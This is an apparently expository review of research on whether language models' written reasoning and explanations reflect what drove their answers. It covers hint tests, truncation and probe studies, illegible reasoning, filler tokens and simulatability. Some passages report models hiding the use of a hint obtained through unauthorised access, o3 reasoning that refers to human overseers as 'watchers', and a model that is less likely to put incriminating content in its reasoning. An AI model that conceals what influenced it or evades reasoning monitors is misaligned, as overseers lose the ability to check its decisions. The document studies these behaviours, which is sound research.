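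Another of their tests gave a more favourable result. They trained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. This standard is lenient, because a chain counts as faithful if it has just one such step.

They also drew 128 samples per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this probability approached 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. It hardly rose at all when the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares marking the answer. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rise as a sign of incompleteness and a flat line as a sign of real unfaithfulness. However, the probability of at least one mention goes up with the number of attempts whenever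 the model mentions the hint now and then. If each explanation had an independent 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the probability for sixteen would be:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The result for Gemma is therefore what one would expect from a model that leaves the hint out about seven times in eight.

The argument from causal mediation is stronger. This method divides the hint's effect on the answer into a part that passes through the changed reasoning and a part that bypasses it. Reasoning that did not mention the hint could still carry some of its effect. So an unmentioned hint does not prove that the model had already chosen its answer and that the written reasoning played no part in the choice.

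Omissions also occur without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a tool that separates a network's activations into patterns that researchers can associate with concepts. Removing the patterns present both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first made the answer less probable, but the corresponding concepts did not always appear in the written reasoning.

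How serious an omission is depends on what the reader wants to know. A judge who takes a bribe may write a ruling in which every legal argument is sound and influenced the decision. A law student could still learn from the ruling, but an anti-corruption investigator would need to know about the bribe, which the ruling omits.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Causal tests change the chain of thought itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed several in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks. In the simplest, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four sentences did not change the answer.

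In another test, a language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television, 24 percent of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the percentage of the population with at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and reached 7.2 percent, which was one of the options. After the rewrite changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, found no such option and chose 4.67 percent instead, so its answer clearly depended on the written step.

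Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent on three sets of science questions. The model answered 82 to 96 percent of the science questions correctly without reasoning, compared with 28 percent of the algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text helped in ways a reader could not see. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no content, and its accuracy did not improve. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit did not seem to depend on information hidden in the exact wording. These results come from a 2023 model that wrote about four sentences at a time, and may not hold for models that write thousands of words.

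If changing the written reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model did not need that text to reach it, but the text may still describe the process correctly. A model could work through three steps in its activations, settle on an answer and then write down the same three steps. Cutting the written steps would not change the answer, even though they were accurate. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful, but they see no strong reason to expect it.

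When changing the text does change the answer, the text influenced the answer, but perhaps not through the argument it contains. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions after reading a chain of thought with its sentences in random order. Accuracy stayed close to its level with the original order in all eight model configurations and on all three datasets. It fell much further when individual words were shuffled, and keeping short runs of words together recovered much of the loss. The models were using the text, but hardly depended on the order of the steps in its argument. One possible reason is that the model picks out the sentence stating the conclusion, which a shuffled chain still contains.

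### When the answer comes before the end of the reasoning

A model's activations can be used to estimate when it settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the activations. They also interrupted the model and forced it to answer. Finally, they showed the unfinished text to a monitor, another language model that had to say which answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

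On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify an answer in the text. In one example of what Boppana and colleagues call performative text, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90 percent as soon as the question ended, and it did not change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

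To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference of 0 means that the answer became readable from the text at the same rate as from the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where the questions usually require several steps. The gap between benchmarks was smaller for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond, so much of its reasoning on the harder questions was performative too.

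A probe can show that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model has decided on one. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model itself, and they follow the same pattern. The monitor scored low partly because its instructions let it give no answer when the text had not yet reached one. This was meant to discourage it from solving the problem itself. A knowledgeable reader could often guess what DeepSeek-R1 would say about the New World Order from the question alone. In such cases, the main thing the text leaves out is that the model is already confident.

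Some phrases do give some information about the model's confidence. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0 percent of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or above throughout, and 4.5 percent in the rest. The paper's abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but these figures show a much weaker association. A single "wait" is only weak evidence that the model was not confident throughout, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.25. Such phrases also did not reliably occur close to a shift in the probe's confidence.

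Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to locate the sentence at which the answer becomes stable. They cut the reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The study tested three reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. In gpt-oss-20b, the model it examined most closely, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, with the largest increase typically 4.6 times the next largest.

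How much text followed that sentence depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 often settled on its answer after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b did so after 43 to 68 percent. Scalena and colleagues call the text after that point epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer.

They tested this on competition mathematics by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they altered 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 percent when they altered 20 percent of those after it. The comparison is not quite even, because the runs with errors after the boundary still contained all the correct reasoning before it, whereas the other runs contained only the corrupted part. The model also still took the later text into account, since it changed its answer in 28 percent of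 runs when half of the later numbers were altered.

The word "epiphenomenal" therefore seems too strong. Someone who adds up a bill and then checks it will usually get the same total, but the check is still useful because it could have revealed a mistake. Researchers could test whether the later text works as a check by planting a mistake just before the boundary and measuring how often the model corrects it.

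### Tasks that require written reasoning

The evidence so far suggests that models often leave out what influenced them and keep writing after they have an answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues that this matters less when the model could not do the reasoning without writing it out. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make a similar claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

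METR began with the same hints as the earlier experiments, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were integers, so a correct one almost certainly came from the hint rather than a guess. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue might state the answer outright, while harder ones gave it as the number of characters in a phrase plus 4,002 or hid it in an email exchange about a brainteaser. For each clue, METR estimated how well the model could solve it without writing anything down.

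METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the reasoning to acknowledge that it used the clue. The relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step, even if it doesn't mention the clue. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict test because it gives a false source for the calculation. It passes the relaxed test because it contains the calculation that produced the answer.

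On the strict definition, the three models were unreliable even with complex clues. On the relaxed definition, they almost never failed when they needed written reasoning to use the clue. METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 such runs. This is somewhat expected, because a model that cannot solve a clue without writing has to write something that helps, and the relaxed test checks for those steps. The result is still informative, because the models could have written the steps in a form that no reader could follow.

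METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem and the reasoning without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those without. A positive result therefore favours clue use by a likelihood ratio of:

0.993 / 0.038 ≈ 26

This is strong evidence, but it is not enough on its own if models rarely use clues. If they used a clue in 1 percent of runs, only about a fifth of the positive results would be correct.

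The detection rate was still about 99 percent for clues that the models could understand without any reasoning, probably because the mathematics problem itself remained too hard. If a model fails to solve a problem but still gives the correct integer, its argument has a gap, whether or not it mentions the clue. The hint tests on exam questions don't produce such a gap, because a model can easily write a plausible argument for a wrong option.

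METR's prompt may have made the models' reasoning more informative than usual. Without special instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR wrote what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use them. METR acknowledges that this could also have made the models mention the clues more often.

### Does difficulty explain the conflicting results?

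The difficulty of a question probably affects whether the model relies on its written reasoning. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can perform in sequence before producing a token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model can use that result as input when it starts again at the first layer. The model therefore doesn't need written reasoning for a question it can answer within the limit, but for a problem that takes more steps, it has to use intermediate results from the text.

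This would explain why the science questions in Lanham and colleagues' experiment needed little reasoning and the algebra problems needed a lot, and why DeepSeek-R1 was more performative on MMLU than on GPQA Diamond. It also fits the hint tests, since a model can take in a professor's opinion without writing anything about it.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer more often on tasks where the model was normally less accurate: 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics problems (normal accuracy 86.5 percent), 22.3 percent on MMLU (74.8 percent) and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of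 difficult reasoning tasks (57.9 percent). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trend. The trend was weaker in a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, where fewer errors carried through to the answer overall.

The researchers had changed numbers in the school mathematics and statements in the other two sets. The kind of error might have caused the difference, so they tested the missing combinations. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5 percent of the school mathematics cases, while wrong numbers did so in 64.5 percent of cases on a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty. But false statements had led to wrong answers in no more than about 24 percent of cases on that same arithmetic task, so the kind of error evidently mattered a great deal there, even if it mattered little on average.

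On the easy problems, the model's recovery from a false step shows only that it did not depend on that step. The model kept writing afterward and may have recovered by recalculating in the new text. They therefore also go too far in concluding that the written reasoning did not determine the answer.

Hard problems carry the opposite risk. A model that answers only 58 percent of questions correctly may get one wrong on the second attempt even without a planted error. Jia and Mu partly address this by showing that continuations ending in a wrong answer repeated more of the planted words than the others did. Two human annotators also agreed on every case about whether an error had spread. But in one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases first attributed to the planted error, the annotators reclassified 40 percent as cases where the model had ignored it. A better control would be to cut the uncorrupted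 reasoning at the same point, let the model continue, and count how often it goes wrong.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested whether models use the steps they state. They invented facts linking made-up names and asked two small Qwen3 models to follow chains of two to six links, stating each step. They then replaced the activations at a stated step with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model used the step, its answer should change to the one implied by the new result. The 4-billion-parameter model's answer changed this way in 76.9 percent of cases, with little variation by chain length. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 68.4 percent with two links to 29.7 percent with six.

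The smaller, weaker model appeared to rely less on its reasoning as the problem became harder, but this may be because it made more mistakes after the replacement. It still had to follow the remaining links correctly to reach the predicted answer, so if it used the altered step and then made a mistake, it would count as not having used the step. Longer chains leave more room for such mistakes. When the researchers edited the visible text instead, the model also reached the predicted answer much less often on long chains, which supports this explanation.

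The commitment-boundary study is a more serious complication. Scalena and colleagues kept only the runs in which reasoning had substantially increased the model's confidence in its answer, and excluded those where it could already answer correctly without reasoning. Even in the remaining runs, a large part of the text came after the answer had settled, and how much did so depended more on the model than on the task. A chain of thought may therefore contain a few steps that are necessary for reaching the answer among many that are not.

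Difficulty is also only a rough guide to whether reasoning is necessary. On one set of hard logic questions, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 42 percent without reasoning and 43 percent with it, yet the reasoning changed its answers more than on any other task except algebra.

Difficulty therefore partly reconciles the two sets of results. It helps predict whether a chain of thought contains work that led to the answer, which an investigator can check by testing the model without reasoning. But METR's strict test showed that, for complex clues, difficulty does not predict whether the text will acknowledge everything that influenced the model.

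### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Many reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate section, often called thinking tokens, before the answer meant for the user. A single response can therefore contain two accounts of the same decision. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared these accounts in 10,506 responses from the twelve open-weight models, all of which had followed a misleading hint. He searched both parts for words connected with the hint, with these results:

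| Where the words appeared | Responses | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4 |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4 |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8 |

When only the thinking or only the answer mentioned the hint, it was the thinking in more than 99 percent of cases. An answer that does not mention the hint is poor evidence that the model wrote nothing about it, because about 82 percent of the 7,056 such answers in the sample followed thinking that mentioned the hint.

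A mismatch between a model's thinking and its final answer is more informative than two different explanations from separate runs, because the model can draw on its earlier thinking when it writes the answer. If the thinking discusses a leaked answer and the final text gives only a scientific argument, the model had information about the leak but didn't mention it. That rules out one kind of confabulation, in which the model never registered the leak and made up a reason. But it doesn't prove that the leak decided the answer, since the thinking might mention the leak only to reject it.

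The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the thinking varied considerably with the type of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 38.7 percent mentioned it only in the thinking and 58.8 percent mentioned it in both parts. The thinking-only share was 62.7 percent when the hint came from unauthorised access, and Young describes such responses as "covert compliance". It was highest, at 72.2 percent, when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before. That influence doesn't look bad, so a tendency to conceal influences that do may not fully explain the pattern.

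Differences between models also suggest more ordinary causes than concealment. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers, although its thinking did in 93 percent of cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the thinking and the answer diverged in only 19.6 percent of cases. A model trained to favour short answers would leave out the hint along with most other details. To distinguish brevity from concealment, researchers could compare how often answers omit the hint with how often they omit other considerations that took up as much space in the thinking.

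The word search may also overstate the divergence. Thinking sections are usually much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain one of the words. Some of those words, such as "source", "pattern", "evaluation" and "consistent", are common in exam reasoning even without a hint. Every response in the sample had followed the hint, so the figures also cannot show how often a model mentions a hint in its thinking and then ignores it. Without that rate, they cannot show how strongly a mention suggests that the model followed the hint.

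## What can reasoning text that nobody can read tell us?

The chains of thought described so far were in ordinary language. Reasoning models sometimes write text that people cannot follow, which makes it look worthless as evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents a study with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems and published samples of such text from OpenAI's model o3. One sample reads, "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade."

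The study found some of these words far more often in o3's reasoning than in general web text. The Decoder reports that a few had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers", for example, often stood for human overseers. Others, such as "illusions" and "overshadow", kept changing meaning. A reader could therefore learn what "watchers" usually means, but "disclaim illusions" has no fixed translation. *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that the same odd words appear in published reasoning from the later models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

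Some models also switch between languages while reasoning. DeepSeek discouraged this in R1 by rewarding the model for the proportion of its reasoning that was in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. The mixing may have been useful, or the extra reward may have competed with the reward for correct answers.

### Garbled text from a faulty server

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported much worse breakdowns in R1, including "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual answer options, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility. The average score was 4.30, and 29.4 percent of the samples scored above 7.

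The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected that the company hosting the model had set it up badly. Running Jose's code with a different host gave an average score of about 2.3, with none above 5. The new host's version of R1 also gave more correct answers. On questions where the original reasoning had been highly illegible on average, the original version was wrong 78 percent of the time and the new one 48 percent. The garbled text was therefore evidence more about the original host's setup than about how R1 reasons. Jose found the results convincing and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

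Jose had also drawn 100 samples for each of 100 questions to see whether more legible reasoning led to more correct answers. There was very little correlation overall, although on many individual questions more legible reasoning did either better or worse. He argued that illegible reasoning might still help a model, even if legible reasoning would have helped it more. nostalgebraist agreed that whether illegible reasoning helps at all is a separate question from whether legible reasoning helps more, and had compared the garbled reasoning only with readable reasoning. A researcher would have to remove the garbled reasoning to find out whether it was better than no reasoning.

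### What removing the text would show

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text. One is that the model has developed a shorthand that helps it reason. Another is that the odd words are leftovers from training. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, so if a model happens to repeat a word while solving a problem, training can reinforce the repetition along with the solution. The text could also help just by being long, for example by moving the model away from a line of reasoning where it was stuck.

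Meta's report on its Code World Model, quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's post, fits the idea that gibberish is left over from training. Gibberish usually lowered the model's reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* found nonsensical tokens alongside high accuracy in several training set-ups, especially at high temperatures. This also fits, because a high temperature produces more odd tokens for training to reinforce.

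The explanations predict different results when a researcher edits the text:

| If the unreadable text is | Deleting it | Replacing it with equally long filler | Putting its meaning into plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful shorthand | Accuracy falls a lot | Accuracy falls a lot | Little change, if the translation is right |
| Leftovers from training | Little or no change | Little or no change | Little or no change |
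| Useful only for its length | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change, if the length stays similar |

Deletion alone therefore cannot identify a shorthand. Jose also warns that a model may do worse after a deletion just because the edited text is unlike anything it would normally write. The result may also differ between models. One commenter on the reinforcement learning study expects some models to make no use of their gibberish, some to use it but do equally well without it, and others to depend on it.

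### Tokens that help without meaning anything

Filler tokens show that text can help a model through its length alone. When Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with dots in 2023, its accuracy did not improve. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this was not a limit of the transformer design. They trained a small model with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list of numbers contained three that satisfy:

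xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10)

In this task, the model adds each digit position separately and keeps only the last digit of the sum. The numbers 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10, which leaves 0 in each position. The model reached 100 percent accuracy with a row of dots before the answer, but it failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

The dots give the model more positions at which to compute. At each one it can add a different pair of numbers, and in the next layer it can check for a third number that completes the sum. This works because the pairs do not depend on one another. Dots cannot replace reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before, since they add no layers and record no results. The model learned to use them only when its training included examples that broke the problem into independent sums; examples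 in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough.

Large models can now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots between the question and the answer for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On systems of equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi's from 18 to 36 percent. In a test of simple addition, counting sequences and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less. This is some evidence that o3's disordered strings are not mere filler, since a plain row of dots would probably work better.

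Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the model was computing. This method converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens they would favour as output. In one task the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number appeared in the activations at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the answer was correct. When it was wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum didn't, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

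They also tested whether the answer depended on these activations. In a task with one fact and one given number, they replaced the stored activations at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. In a separate procedure, a language model interpreted the decoded tokens and recovered 82 to 94 percent of the intermediate values. The tasks had simple intermediate values that the researchers knew in advance, so decoding would probably be harder for open-ended reasoning.

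### Training on the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning text has to be about the problem. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from the paths alone. Others also learned to write out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. A third group learned from the same records of A\*'s steps, but the researchers had shuffled them so that each maze came with the record for a different maze.

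Two methods of generating the training mazes gave these results on new mazes of the same type:

| Training data | Correct paths, first maze type | Correct paths, second maze type |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% on this type, after training on the first |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Shuffled search records | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given. On the first maze type, they still did much better than models trained on paths alone, so a correct written search cannot explain the improvement. The irrelevant records may have worked like dots, giving the models extra computation in a familiar format.

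The models trained on correct records may still have used what they wrote, because two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. On the first maze type, 97.7 percent of the correct paths came after a valid written search, under a strict check that rejected any search with a single illegal step. Only a causal test that altered the steps while a model was solving a maze could show whether it used its search.

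Later training can weaken the connection between correct paths and valid searches. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. For the model trained on correct records of the second maze type, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the proportion of correct paths with a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. For the model trained on the first type, validity rose slightly.

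### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Even when reasoning is easy to read, it may be hard to tell which parts affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a model solving a geometry problem. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent because it led the model to a sign error.

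They measured the importance of every step in this way:

importance = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

To estimate the probabilities, they let the model continue 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction, allowing for sampling error. The main tests used mathematics problems and small Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, with its longer thinking mode turned off, only about 2 percent of steps were consequential.

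Du and colleagues then asked four language models to judge the importance of each step from the text, and scored each model on how well it ranked consequential steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02. Because the measured importance was itself an estimate, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6. The best model reached between a ninth and a sixth of the attainable score.

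Training the judges on measured examples helped, mainly when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer. On problems from the familiar sets, their scores reached 0.28 to 0.30 for responses with wrong answers, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 for those with correct answers. Among the 0.5 percent of steps that the stronger judges ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were consequential in the wrong responses and 8 to 16 percent in the correct ones. One reason may be that models often arrived at a wrong answer only in the step that stated it, and such a step is easy to recognise.

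These results concern language models as judges, so they do not show how well people would do. They also depend on measuring a step's importance by how much writing it down changes the probability of the answer. By this measure, a necessary calculation counts as unimportant if the model would almost certainly have performed it anyway. A judge who picked it out would score lower despite being right about its role in the argument. To predict the measured importance, a reader has to know what else the model might have written at that point, which the finished text does not show.

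### Reasoning text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes how reasoning text can be useful to a model without explaining anything to a reader. It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each reset. The person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps including private abbreviations, and would leave out most of their thinking between resets.

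In their notation, Sₖ is the text so far, M(Sₖ) is the model's next token and ⊕ joins the two:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

On this view, the text is a computational state, meaning stored information that determines what happens next. A state need not record how it was produced. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate 42 from the earlier numbers, but those numbers do not show which formula it used. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work equally well, but its record would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and a reader who took those numbers literally would be wrong about all of them.

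The example shows what is possible, but real models may not work this way. 1a3orn doubts that a model would invent a code when ordinary words already carry fine differences in meaning. Filler tokens also fit the idea of stored state poorly, because a row of dots is the same for every question, so the dots themselves cannot store an intermediate result. The model recomputes the result from the question, using the extra positions. Levy and colleagues do accept that each added token slightly increases the available computation, regardless of its content.

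### Where legibility and evidence come apart

The models that learned from shuffled maze records write readable text that gives little evidence of how they work. Someone who knows the A\* algorithm can follow each line, but cannot learn from the lines how the model found its path. Readable text can also leave out what a reader most needs to know. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

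The garbled R1 samples are an example of the opposite. On the faulty host, 42 of the 60 most illegible responses led to wrong answers. Given the overall error rate that nostalgebraist reports for that host, about 35 percent of its wrong answers followed highly illegible reasoning, compared with about 10 percent of its other answers. Garbling was therefore evidence of a wrong answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Hard questions probably explain part of this, because R1 also made more mistakes than usual on many of the same questions on the other host. But a user of the faulty host could have treated garbled reasoning as a warning without understanding any of it.

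## Do self-explanations help predict what the model will do?

Readers of a model's explanation often want to know what the model will do in other cases. If it rejects a loan application and says the applicant's income was too low, a reader can guess how it would treat the same applicant with a higher income. Simulatability is how much better an observer can predict the model's answers to nearby cases after reading the explanation. The predictions can be checked against the model's actual answers, so nobody has to know the true cause of the original answer.

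Observers often guess correctly without an explanation, so researchers measure how much it adds. But an observer who is already right 90 percent of the time can improve by at most 10 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the improvement by the most that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, meaning a third of the errors are gone. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is half as large, but its normalized gain is 0.5. A negative value means that observers did worse after reading the explanations.

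### Eighteen models and five observers

In that study, Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read a short description and chose between two answers. Six of the seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes above $50,000, and bank customers opening a savings product. In the seventh, the model chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs, each made up of a question and a nearby counterfactual.

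Five language models, four of which were also among the 18 tested, acted as observers. They received the original question, the tested model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicted that model's answer to the counterfactual with and without its explanation. On average, the explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a normalized gain of 34.7 percent.

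No explanation could have produced perfect predictions, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues asked two open models the same questions many times and calculated the normalized gain of an observer who always predicted the most likely answer. It would have been 77.8 percent for one model and 91.0 percent for the other. The measured gains were about 35 percent for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

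Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect too many changes in the model's answers. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, observers wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent with it. An explanation can reduce this error just by making the original answer seem well supported, whatever reasons it gives. The two observers least prone to the error gained only about 5 points of accuracy from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

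For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the chains of thought. The chains of thought were about five times as long, which may have made the important factors harder to find. The models also rated their confidence in each answer. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high and by 4.5 when it was low, although the models rarely reported low confidence. Yet the high-confidence answers were correct less often than the low-confidence ones (57 percent against 68). The ratings were therefore a poor report of whether the answer was right, but they gave some information about how helpful the explanation was.

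Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers were wrong after reading it, which happened in about 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The observers were wrong about a fifth of the time on average, so if their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong in only about 3 cases in 10,000. Something in these cases evidently misled them all, but it was not necessarily the explanation. An explanation can meet the definition even if all five observers would have been wrong without it.

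Misleading explanations did not mainly conceal the use of race or sex. On the income questions, changing the person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely. In the breast cancer cases, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Some individual cases still looked like concealment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and its explanation was mainly that she was a manager. It predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job did not earn that much. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed, this pair does not show which one affected the prediction.

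### Choosing the nearby cases

These results depend on which cases count as nearby. If a case is too different, the observer may need information that no explanation of the first answer would contain. In an earlier example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The observer then has to predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

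Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. For the six datasets of personal records, Mayne and colleagues therefore used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic, but features that are correlated in life also tend to stay correlated in the test. If a model's answers about employees depended on salary but its explanation cited seniority, the explanation would still predict many of the answers correctly, because senior employees are usually better paid. An executive on a very low salary would separate the two factors, but Mayne and colleagues give that combination as an example of an unrealistic case. Using real records makes sense for measuring prediction, but it makes the test weaker at showing which factor the model used.

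The format also made explaining easier than usual, because the personal records had only 8 to 13 features, there were two possible answers, and the prompt asked for the most important factors. Even so, the normalized gain varied from 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions to 6.0 percent on the car dilemmas. Some models' explanations of the dilemmas made the observers less accurate. For Gemma 3 12B, the normalized gain was −30.4 percent.

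In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied less orderly behaviour. They had a language model search the responses to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for anything surprising. It then edited the prompts and collected new responses to find out what affected the behaviour. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and its chain of thought gave the show's success as the reason. When the show came last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

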